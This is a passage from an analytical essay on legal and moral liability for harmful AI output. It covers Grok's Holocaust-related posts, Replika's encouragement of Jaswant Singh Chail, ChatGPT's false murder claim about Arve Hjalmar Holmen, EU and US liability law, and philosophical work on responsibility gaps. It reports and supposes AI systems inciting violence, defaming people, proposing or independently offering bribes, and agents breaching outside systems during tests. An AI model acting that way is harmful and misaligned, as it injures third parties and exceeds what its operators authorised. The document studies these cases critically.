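French press law sets an unusual order of liability for offences committed online. The publication's director is liable as the main offender if the message was fixed before it reached the public. Otherwise the author is liable, or, if there is no author to prosecute, the "producer", whom French courts have identified as the person who took the initiative of creating the service. Lawmakers designed this order so that somebody would answer for every publication. It fits a bot better than most criminal rules do because it allows for a missing author.

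France's Constitutional Council limited this rule in 2011. It held that someone who runs a website cannot be criminally liable as its producer merely because of a user's message that he did not know about before it went online. Musk could argue that he did not know about the Auschwitz post beforehand either. The prosecutors could answer that the Council was protecting people who host other people's messages, whereas xAI's own system wrote this one. French courts do not seem to have decided the point.

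The sequence also leads to individuals, because French law excludes companies from criminal liability for offences to which the sequence applies. The Holocaust denial count is therefore doubtful against the three companies, though they could face other counts. It also looks doubtful against Yaccarino if it rests on the Auschwitz post, because she left X in July 2025, four months before the post appeared. Grok had also posted in May 2025 that it was sceptical about the number of Jews murdered, but casting doubt on a figure is a weaker basis for the charge than denying what the gas chambers were for.

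### When a user publishes the text

Suppose a man asks a model for a leaflet urging people to attack a hostel for asylum seekers, and he posts it. He can be guilty of incitement in any of these countries, although in America only if the attack is imminent and likely. The English offence, for example, is publishing or distributing the material, regardless of who wrote it. His prompt may help convict him, because it records in his own words what he wanted. Prosecutors rarely have such a record when someone writes his own leaflet.

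The developer's staff would not normally know about his plan, so they would not be accomplices. The difficult case is someone who sets up an account to post a model's text automatically and never reads it. An American court would probably acquit him of incitement because he lacked intent. An English court would ask whether he had reason to suspect what the account was posting, and he might well have if he had told the model to be as provocative as possible.

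### When a bot publishes by itself

A user who tags a bot and deliberately steers it into a hateful public reply might be guilty. He would be using the bot as an innocent agent, though with less control over its words than someone who dictates a message. A user who asks an ordinary question and gets a hateful answer has done nothing wrong.

If no user wanted the post, prosecutors have to look at the people who run the account. American prosecutors would almost certainly fail for lack of intent. German prosecutors would need evidence that a manager had foreseen such posts and accepted them. xAI's explanation that an update went wrong suggests otherwise, at least for July 2025, but an internal message in which a manager predicted such posts and dismissed the danger would provide that evidence. English prosecutors would find state of mind the easiest to prove, but they would first have to prove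 that the company had "published" a post that its software generated and sent.

If staff learn about a post and leave it up, the case resembles ones that courts have already decided. In 2011, Julien Sanchez, a French politician, failed to remove other people's hateful comments about Muslims from his public Facebook page. A French court convicted him as the page's producer, and in *Sanchez v. France* (2023) the European Court of Human Rights found that the conviction had not violated his freedom of expression. If a politician can be convicted over strangers' comments, it is hard to see why a company should be safer when it knowingly leaves up its own bot's posts. That reasoning does not cover a post that the company deletes quickly, even if millions of people have already read it.

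### When a chatbot urges one person in private

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a character called Sarai on Replika, an app that provides AI companions. When he told Sarai that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, the app generated a reply describing this as "very wise", and later generated messages reassuring him that he could do it. Nobody charged the company behind Replika, but Chail pleaded guilty to offences including one under the Treason Act 1842. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning in a psychiatric hospital.

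Offences of public incitement do not cover such a conversation, because it has only one reader. English law can still punish private encouragement. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person commits an offence by doing something capable of encouraging a crime if he intends to encourage it, or if he believes that the crime will be committed and that his act will encourage it. This applies even if the crime never takes place. A friend who had sent Chail the same messages, knowing that he was serious, would very probably have been guilty. But under the Act, a person is not taken to have intended encouragement merely because it was foreseeable, and no employee appears to have known what Chail was planning.

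Jonathan Hall, the British government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, described the same gap in January 2024 after trying out chatbots that posed as extremists. He pointed out that only human beings can commit terrorism offences, so it was hard to say who would be legally responsible when a chatbot encouraged terrorism.

American law would treat privately urging someone to commit a crime as solicitation, and *Brandenburg* gives a person who does this little protection. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court distinguished proposing a particular crime from advocating lawbreaking in general. A man who tells a friend to kill someone next month can therefore be guilty, while a speaker who tells a crowd that a group of people deserves to die may not be.

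When a model writes the incitement, the private case is harder to prosecute. Thousands of people saw Grok's posts, and some complained within hours, after which xAI's staff could no longer say they did not know. Chail was the only person reading Sarai's messages, and he did not complain. The company that ran Sarai could have learned of them only by monitoring private conversations, which many of its other customers would not have wanted.

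## Laws that assign liability without naming a speaker

If Chail had injured a guard at Windsor Castle, the guard would have needed compensation whether or not anyone at the company behind Sarai was guilty of a crime. A legislature can decide in advance who pays for harm that an AI system causes. The European Union and members of the US Congress have drafted such laws, and a court could apply them without deciding who was speaking.

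### The AI Liability Directive

Someone who sues over harm from an AI system usually has to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Causation is hard to prove when the harm came through a model's output, because the victim has to show why the model generated one sentence and not another. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was a proposal to make this easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about "high-risk" systems, which the EU's AI Act regulates strictly because of what people use them for. Courts would also have presumed, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had led to the output.

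Suppose Brian Lee applies for a job with an employer whose AI system summarises applications and rejects the weakest before anyone reads them. The system describes Lee as a convicted robber and rejects him. Recruitment systems of this kind are high-risk, so Lee could ask the developer for its testing records. If the developer refused, a court could order disclosure, provided Lee had enough evidence to make his claim plausible. A copy of the summary would probably be enough.

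The records might show that the developer never checked whether the system confused people who share a name. Lee could then argue that the developer had broken the AI Act's requirement of appropriate accuracy, which would count as fault. If the developer ignored the court's order, the court would presume that it was at fault. Lee would still have to prove that he lost the job because of the summary, but the court would presume that the missing check had influenced the summary if that was reasonably likely. Lee would not have to explain what happened inside the model, and nobody would have to decide who had called him a robber. The developer could still win by showing, for instance, that the employer had entered another man's criminal record.

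The proposal would have helped Lee much less if his landlord had asked a chatbot about him and then refused him the flat. A general chatbot is not normally high-risk, so Lee could not use the rule on disclosure, and a court would presume causation only if he would otherwise find it excessively difficult to prove. Even that presumption might not apply, because according to the proposal's recitals (the introductory paragraphs explaining its purpose), there was no need to cover cases in which a system only gave information or advice and a person then decided what to do. The landlord made such a decision, and so does the manager who follows the assistant's suggestion of a bribe.

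The Commission reasoned that victims can trace the harm to a human act in these cases, so AI doesn't make causation harder to prove. That is true if Lee sues the landlord, but if he sues the developer, he still has to show why the model generated the accusation, which is the difficulty the Commission wanted to remove. Even if the proposal had become law, it would have done little for people harmed by a chatbot's advice to someone else.

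### Why the Commission withdrew it

EU governments never showed much interest in the proposal, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Some people also doubted that Europe needed it once new product liability rules covered software. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The US vice-president, JD Vance, had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American opposition may have influenced the decision, but notes that the proposal's prospects had not looked good even before the summit.

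Axel Voss, the German conservative steering the proposal through the European Parliament, called the plan to withdraw it a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025). He also accused the Commission of choosing "a Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin). Parliament's internal market committee voted to keep working on the proposal, according to Digital Watch's *EU delays AI liability directive due to stalled negotiations*, while industry groups welcomed its end. The Commission confirmed the withdrawal on 31 July 2025 (Euronews, 2025).

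Nothing has replaced the Commission's 2022 proposal. Calls for new rules returned in 2026 after AI agents got into outside organisations' systems during tests, and Voss is again among the members of parliament who see a gap in the law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president, repeatedly said in October that the AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. The best reply to her is in the 2022 proposal, where the Commission itself explained that safety rules like the AI Act's do not compensate anyone who has been harmed.

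### The new Product Liability Directive

A second proposal that the Commission published on the same day in 2022 became law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they took care. It counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet (Pliauskaite, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, 2024).

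Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, and how it might change by learning after its release. A developer cannot excuse an output by calling it unexpected, because under the recitals a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

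The injured person must prove the defect and show that it caused the damage, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. Courts presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose it, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. They presume causation if the damage is typical of the defect. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

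Two companies can be liable for the same output. The software firm in the bribery example is the manufacturer of the assistant, which it sells under its own name. The developer is the manufacturer of a component, the model, and is also liable if a defect in the model made the assistant defective. A victim can claim the full amount from either company and leave the two companies to divide the cost.

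A business that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it to others also counts as a manufacturer. Roughly, a modification is substantial if it creates or increases a danger and the original manufacturer did not foresee it in its risk assessment. Suppose a consultancy buys the finished assistant, fine-tunes it on its own files and sells the result. It can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that its changes did not affect. That defence suits a machine with a new motor better than a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and training on insecure code has made models give criminal advice on unrelated subjects. The consultancy would therefore find it very hard to prove that its changes had left any part of the model's behaviour unaffected.

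#### The deadline of 9 December 2026

An EU directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and member states must pass the laws for this one by 9 December 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's survey of their progress, *EU Product Liability Directive*, explains that the new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December. Many governments will probably miss the deadline, since Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found draft bills in only about a third of the member states in June 2026.

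In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person normally can't rely on the directive against a private company. Judges there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the state may have to pay compensation for the delay. Unless someone substantially modifies them, models already on the market stay under the old rules, which do not mention software. Because companies replace their models often, the exception for older models should soon matter less than the late national laws.

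#### What it does not compensate

Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. The European Parliament's summary lists death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property. The directive also covers the destruction or corruption of data that the victim didn't use for work.

A family like Megan Garcia's could therefore bring a claim in Europe. So could a person injured by an attacker who had a chatbot's help, because a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The victim would have to show that a chatbot that gives such help is defective, but would not have to show that the company was careless, as a plaintiff must in a negligence claim like Vandana Joshi's in Florida.

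The directive leaves out much of the harm that false or unlawful advice causes. Much like American product law, it does not cover Lee's lost reputation or Moffatt's overpayment. It also excludes the honest bidders in the bribery example, both because they are companies and because their loss is purely financial.

Under the recitals, information is not a product, and even an injured user could face that objection. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was separate from the printed paper.

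A developer could say the same about a chatbot that calls a deadly mushroom edible. The user could reply that a program that misidentifies mushrooms does not work, while the newspaper was a sound product that contained a mistake. American courts made a similar distinction between faulty aeronautical charts and the mushroom encyclopedia. The user has the better argument, because including AI systems in the directive would have very little effect on chatbots if courts treated every answer as mere information. But the recital gives developers a real defence, and a court will have to settle the point.

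### National fault law and data protection

The directive leaves other claims under national law intact. In France, anyone whose fault causes damage must pay for it, even if the loss is purely financial. An honest bidder there could claim for the lost chance of winning the contract if he could prove that the software firm had been careless and that this led to the bribe. In Germany he would probably fail, because German law normally compensates for carelessness only when it harms certain protected interests, such as health, property and personality rights. A customer in Moffatt's position could often rely on contract law instead.

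For Lee, data protection law may be more useful. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate. Whoever decides why and how to process the data (the controller) must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. A false sentence about Lee is information about him regardless of who, if anyone, is speaking.

In March 2025 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he was serving 21 years in prison for murdering two of his sons. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and number of children. An American defamation claim would fail because Holmen had asked about himself, so the statement wasn't published to anyone else, but the GDPR's duty of accuracy doesn't depend on publication.

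A warning that the model makes mistakes also protects the company less here than it protected OpenAI in *Walters*. A taskforce of European data protection authorities concluded in 2024 that such warnings are helpful but do not satisfy the duty of accuracy.

Authorities can fine a controller and order it to correct or erase data. Victims can sue for compensation, including for distress, and the controller avoids liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible. If the developer and the deployer are both controllers involved in the same processing, either may have to pay the full compensation.

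The GDPR's weak point is correcting errors. In an earlier complaint by noyb, about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI reportedly said it could not block the wrong date without also blocking other information about him. Filtering out Lee's name would likewise stop a chatbot from answering questions about every other Brian Lee. The GDPR also protects only the personal data of living people, so it could not have helped the Munich publishers as companies, and Moffatt could not have used it because the chatbot's error was about fares.

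### American proposals

American bills tend to assign liability first to the developer. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law, which would settle the issue Judge Conway faced in *Garcia*. Developers could be liable for defective design, failing to warn and breaking express promises about the system. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill's definition of harm is much wider than the European directive's and includes financial and reputational injury, so Lee could at least bring a claim.

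The limits on deployers' liability could be a problem in version B. If the software firm fine-tuned the model on bad procurement advice, it probably modified the model substantially. But if it only instructed the model to put winning above everything else, it could argue that it used the model as the developer intended, even though that instruction may have done more to bring about the suggestion than anything the developer did.

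The AI LEAD Act has not become law, and neither chamber appears to have voted on it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Interest in liability has grown since then, partly because of the same incidents that revived the European debate. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models at a hearing on 30 September 2026. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their agents, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

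The SAFE AI Act is a broader safety proposal from three members of the House of Representatives. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), emphasizing safety rules, incident reports and civil penalties. The later discussion draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a regime that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls ambitious. On 4 December it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. If it passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

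Protecting third parties first makes sense because a user chose the product and accepted its terms, while Lee and the honest bidders did neither. But a rule limited to third parties would not help a user who followed dangerous advice and injured himself.

The word "actions" may matter more. If the assistant emails the official and offers the bribe on its own initiative, it has clearly taken an action that the developer did not intend and harmed an honest bidder, who is a third party. If it only suggests the bribe to the manager, or tells the landlord that Lee is a robber, a developer could argue that the assistant only generated text and that a person acted on it. Since the sponsors had hacking in mind, they may not have considered false accusations. A wide definition of "actions" could include them, but it would then have to be consistent with the Constitution's fault requirement for defamation.

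### Developer, deployer or both

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a model's output, who that is depends on where the error came from. The developer is best placed to correct errors that come from training, while the deployer can more easily check answers about its own business and rewrite its own instructions, such as the software firm's instruction to put winning first.

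The developer and the deployer also know different things. The developer has tested the model and may see the same failure in many products. The deployer knows its customers and what they ask, but usually has no access to the training data. If only one of them were liable, the other would have little reason to share what it knows. If developers paid all the damages, the software firm could keep its reckless instruction and pay nothing.

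Supporters of strict developer liability reply that somebody has to bear the risks of a technology whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argues that developers who don't pay for the harm they cause pass their risks on to everyone else. If a model brings more benefit than harm, its developer should be able to pay for the harm and still make a profit. This argument is persuasive for physical disasters but works less well for text, because a developer pays for a harmful answer while receiving only a small part of the value of a useful one. The developer may therefore make the model refuse too much.

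The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published two model bills for American states in July 2026. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would treat the most advanced models as products and allow joint liability across the whole chain of companies involved. The other bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would make developers of such models strictly liable, but only for catastrophic harm. It would also rule out the defence that a model acted autonomously or had intentions of its own, so a developer could not use the argument the tribunal attributed to Air Canada.

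Lawmakers also have to consider who can pay. A large developer can usually afford a judgment that would bankrupt a small software firm, though a bank that deploys a start-up's model may be richer than the start-up. Developers are hard to insure because one flaw can cause thousands of claims at once, whereas an airline's mistake about its own fares affects only that airline's business. A powerful developer can also use contracts to shift liability back to its customers by requiring them to reimburse it. The institute's strict-liability bill would make such terms void for the developers it covers.

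Joint liability, as under the Product Liability Directive, seems the best general rule. Lee could sue whichever company he could find without having to work out whether the accusation came from training or from an instruction. The main drawback is that a careful deployer may have to pay the whole amount if the developer is bankrupt.

Open-weight models are harder to fit into this scheme. Once developers publish the weights, they cannot monitor the model's use, add a filter or recall it, which favours making the deployer liable. The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for that product. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that gives its weights away to attract customers to its paid services.

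The developer still decided to publish the model, knowing that it could not take it back. It can test beforehand how easily fine-tuning makes the model dangerous. Since Domingues and colleagues found that the effect varies widely between models, a developer that skips such tests may be careless even if it has no control over what happens later. The developer's liability matters most when a criminal runs the model on his own computer. There is no deployer to sue, so if the criminal has no money, exempting the developer would leave the victim without compensation.

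## Moral responsibility when nobody intended the words

A strict liability rule can require a company to compensate a victim without settling whether anyone there did wrong. Blaming someone means judging that they acted badly, and it would be unfair to do that only because they are easy to find and have insurance.

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. Under the control condition, the person must have been able to act differently in a way that affected the outcome. Under the knowledge condition, he must have known, or should have known, what he was doing and what might come of it. His attitude then affects how much blame he deserves. Intending a harm is normally worse than recklessly ignoring a risk, which is worse than negligently failing to notice it.

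In version B of the bribery example, the main possible ground for blame is negligence, because nobody at the software firm or the developer intended the assistant to suggest a bribe. A few philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman, doubt that people deserve blame for a harm that never crossed their minds, unless their ignorance resulted from something they did knowing it was wrong. That seems too lenient, because a patient has good reason to blame a surgeon who forgets to count the sponges and leaves one inside him, even if the surgeon never thought about it.

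### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from how people normally assign responsibility for machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for what happens, because the manual told him what to expect. If it does not, the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down his house with a candle has himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the blame falls on its maker. Matthias thinks that learning machines break this arrangement:

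1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if he knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour while it operates.
3. Neither its maker nor its operator can therefore predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. It would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for some of what it does.
5. Society will not give up such machines, so it has to deal with harms for which nobody is responsible.

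One of his examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and his company loses money. The manufacturer can answer that the system had changed its own settings since installation.

The second step fits chatbots poorly because most do not change their underlying model as they talk to users, but the third step still holds. Matthias also points out that nobody can look up what a neural network has learned, only test how it behaves, and no developer can test every prompt.

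The fourth step is the weakest. Matthias argues that statistics cannot help, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not rule out an error in one of them. But people often deserve blame for taking statistical risks. A driver who speeds past a school deserves blame even though he does not know whether he will hit a child, or which one. In a footnote, Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers, which is much of what a critic would say about a careless software firm.

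Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, gives a version of the argument that does not depend on prediction alone. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. He then considers who could be responsible for this war crime:

- The programmers are not, if they were careful and told the army about the weapon's limits. The more the weapon decides for itself, the more blaming them resembles blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
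- The commanding officer would be, if the weapon were merely inaccurate, since an officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will miss. But this weapon chose its target, and he did not control the choice.
- The machine is not, because holding it responsible requires being able to punish it, and punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently to be mere instruments of their commanders but don't understand enough to deserve punishment. He concludes that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

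In version B, the developer is in the programmers' position and the software firm in the officer's. But the procurement manager has no counterpart in Sparrow's story, where the aircraft drops the bomb itself. The manager reads the suggestion and decides whether to act on it, so he is to blame for the bribe, and any gap in responsibility concerns only the suggestion. The comparison is closer if the assistant emails the official and offers the bribe on its own. Even then, Sparrow assumes a machine that acts on its own reasons, and a business assistant probably does not do so in his sense.

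### Whether people remain responsible for the risk

Himmelreich (2019) rejects the assumption that a commander has no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. He argues that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. The software firm is in a similar position because it decides whether the assistant runs, which instructions it receives and who may use it.

That is control over a risk, which is much less than control over a sentence, so it seems best to blame the firm for the risk it took. How much blame it deserves then depends on how large the risk was and how easily the firm could have reduced it. Oddly, on this view, two firms that release equally careless assistants deserve equal blame, even if only one assistant ever suggests a bribe and only that firm makes the news. Larsen's experiments with random seeds showed that chance alone can decide whether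 a model helps with a harmful request. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck, and it is just as hard to resolve in the case of speeding drivers.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard goes further and denies that the technology creates any gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises his reasoning as a dilemma. If responsibility can be traced to a human, there is no gap. If it cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, there is still no gap, because the demand for someone to blame was mistaken.

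The second half of the dilemma holds for lightning, since there is no blame to assign when lightning kills a man, but it is less convincing for the assistant. A human consultant employed by the firm would have deserved blame for proposing the bribe. By using software instead, the firm removed a person who could have been at fault, and the honest bidders can reasonably ask whether it should have done so without another safeguard in his place. Their complaint is then against the firm for how it arranged things, which brings the case back to the first half of the dilemma.

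Kiener (2025) argues, contrary to Matthias and Sparrow, that many people are responsible for the harm AI causes. This fits version B well, because the developer's engineers, the firm's managers and the manager himself could all have prevented the bribe. The practical danger is that each of them can blame the others.

### Companies as groups that can deserve blame

Sometimes no single employee made a serious mistake, and the fault lies in how the company makes decisions. Philip Pettit has shown how a group can decide something that none of its members supports. In a version of his example set in a software firm, three directors agree to release the assistant only if its training data is sound, its tests are adequate and its instructions are harmless. Each director doubts a different condition, so each would vote against the release. But if they vote on the three separately, each condition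 passes two to one, and the firm releases a product that every director thinks is unready.

On Pettit's view, the firm itself can deserve blame, because it can gather evidence, weigh it and change its procedures, and so can meet the conditions of control and knowledge as a group. This view suits charges of carelessness much better than charges of intent, because a company can fail to organise its checks without anyone intending it. Blaming the group should not automatically excuse the individuals, since any of the three directors could have noticed the result of the vote and objected.

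Schulzke's related reply to Sparrow, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, is that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among people of different ranks. Companies rarely have such clear ranks. The developer and the deployer are also separate organisations, and neither can give the other orders.

Sparrow's test, that only something that can suffer can be responsible, would exclude companies as well as machines, since a fine hurts a company's shareholders and staff but the company itself feels nothing. Anyone who blames companies therefore has to drop the test, and can no longer use it to exclude machines. Christian List, who has worked with Pettit on group agency, partly accepts this implication. Danaher reports List's suggestion that some AI systems may be similar enough to group agents to bear a form of responsibility. A company still differs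 greatly from an AI assistant because it contains people who can admit the fault, compensate the victim and prevent a repeat, while the assistant depends on the company for all of that.

### Whether some gaps are acceptable

Danaher also describes a report for the European Commission that distinguishes several gaps in responsibility. After a harm, there may be nobody to explain it publicly, nobody to blame or nobody to pay for it. The liability laws described in the previous section deal with payment, and they could work perfectly without settling who is to blame.

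Danaher himself argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He starts from tragic choices, in which two moral demands conflict and whoever decides has to sacrifice one of them, as when a doctor has two dying patients and one ventilator. People can pretend that the choice is not tragic, make it themselves and live with the consequences, or hand it to someone else, who then carries the burden. If they hand it to a machine, no person has to carry that burden, provided they accept that nobody is fully responsible for the result. He stresses that he is not defending every gap or every case of delegation.

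Danaher's argument does not excuse a company whose model proposes a bribe, because refusing to suggest crimes sacrifices nothing of moral importance. It fits better when a user tells a chatbot that he intends to hurt someone, as Jaswant Singh Chail told his Replika companion. Reporting such messages to the police may save a life, but it also betrays the confidence of many lonely people who would never hurt anybody. A company could let software decide which conversations to report, but someone there has to set the threshold beforehand, knowing roughly how many dangerous users it will miss and how many harmless ones it will expose. Much of the burden that Danaher hopes to remove therefore moves to the people who design the system.

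### Grading the shares in the bribe

Once the manager offers the bribe, he is the main wrongdoer. Under criminal law, the developer and the software firm generally don't share responsibility for what he did, because nobody at either one wanted the bribe or knew about it. Moral theories of complicity can still hold them partly responsible.

Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that a person is accountable for what others do when he intentionally takes part in it, however little difference he makes. His main example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference, but each crew joined in on purpose. On this theory, neither company is complicit in the bribe, because nobody at either company meant to take part in one. The theory is more useful inside a company. If the firm's managers knowingly release an assistant that has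 failed its tests, an engineer who knows this and helps with the launch shares the blame for the release, even if they would have launched without him.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin think a person can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, provided that he contributes to the wrong and knew or should have known that he was doing so. One of their main cases concerns aid workers in the camps for Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide, who fed and treated people while knowing that some of the killers controlled the camps. Roughly, Lepora and Goodin multiply the badness of the wrong, the size of the contribution and the contributor's responsibility for making it, then add something if he shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Because these factors are multiplied, someone who could not have known he was contributing to a wrong bears no blame,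 even if he contributed a great deal.

Applied to the bribe, their approach gives different shares in the two versions.

| Party | Version A: he asks for a bribery plan | Version B: he asks how to win, and the output proposes a bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Main wrongdoer, with full intent from the start | Main wrongdoer once he makes the offer, though the idea was not his |
| Developer | The larger of the two companies' shares, because it decides how the model is trained to refuse | Small, unless the fault was already in the model it supplied |
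| Software firm | Smaller, mainly for choosing a model that helps with crimes or failing to add safeguards | The larger of the two companies' shares if its fine-tuning or its instruction to put winning first led to the suggestion |

In version A, the developer's share of the responsibility depends on what it should have known. It cannot know about this manager, but Wang and colleagues found that some models gave unlawful help far more often than others, so a developer can measure the problem and compare its model with its competitors' models. A developer that did this and trained its model accordingly should bear only a small share, even if a determined user still gets a plan from the model.

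If the manager in version B closes the window without making an offer, there is no bribe in which anyone could be complicit, so Lepora and Goodin's theory does not apply, though the firm may still have been careless. The firm's larger share of the blame in version B also does not necessarily reduce the manager's, since two people who rob a bank together can each be fully to blame.

### Less credit but no less blame

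*Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) explains why a user can be fully to blame for a text he hardly worked on. A person needs some effort, talent or sacrifice to earn credit for a good result, but carelessness is enough to make him blameworthy for a bad one. A language model removes most of the effort, while the user can still be careless. The manager therefore deserves no credit for how ingenious his bribery plan is, but he is still to blame for the bribery.

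They apply this to people who use generated text in ways that harm others. Their argument therefore supports blaming a user for what he adopts, such as a lawyer who files invented citations, but gives no reason to blame the manager in version B for merely receiving a suggestion. Scientific journals follow a similar principle. Porsdam Mann and colleagues note that a language model arguably meets two of the four usual criteria for authorship of a medical paper, since it can contribute to the analysis and draft the text. But it fails the requirement that authors be accountable for the work, which is why *Nature* and *Science* do not accept models as authors.

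Several of the same researchers tested whether the public shares this view. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues analysed answers from 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who skimmed a blog post and published it. Robin had either written the post without AI or generated it with a standard model or one fine-tuned on Robin's earlier writing. The post turned out to be either useful or full of harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

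Participants gave Robin less credit for using the standard model than for writing the post unaided, by about 25 points in the United States, 19 in Britain and 12 in China. (A programming error spoiled the no-AI comparison in Singapore.) Using the model did not significantly reduce the blame in any of the three countries, and in Britain participants blamed Robin about 11 points more. With the personalised model, Robin got nearly as much credit as for writing the post unaided.

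These results fit the asymmetry well, but participants could rate only Robin, not the company that made the model, and Robin had published the post under his or her own name. The study therefore shows that people do not accept "the AI wrote it" as an excuse for publishing something harmful. It leaves open what they would think of a user who acted on a model's harmful suggestion.

### Delegating dishonesty

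The manager in version A says what he wants, but a more careful one might only hint at it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that bear on how tempting it is to hint.

In the first study, 597 Americans saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one to six cents per roll, depending on the number reported. Some reported the numbers themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed by stating a rule for each roll, choosing a set of example reports for it to learn from, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

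| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Gave the program explicit rules | About 75% |
| Chose its training examples | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the percentages among those who did were almost the same. The less participants had to spell out the cheating, the more of them cheated. The figure for the dial may overstate deliberate cheating, because Köbis and colleagues counted every setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, and someone who chose a middle setting may not have thought of it as lying. But the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of those who used the dial dishonestly turned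 it all the way to profit, a setting they can hardly have misunderstood.

The results were milder when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as a manager does with an assistant. When 390 people wrote instructions for the same task, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating. Participants did not ask machines for significantly more cheating than they asked of human helpers. In a similar experiment on declaring taxable income, participants intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human helpers to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

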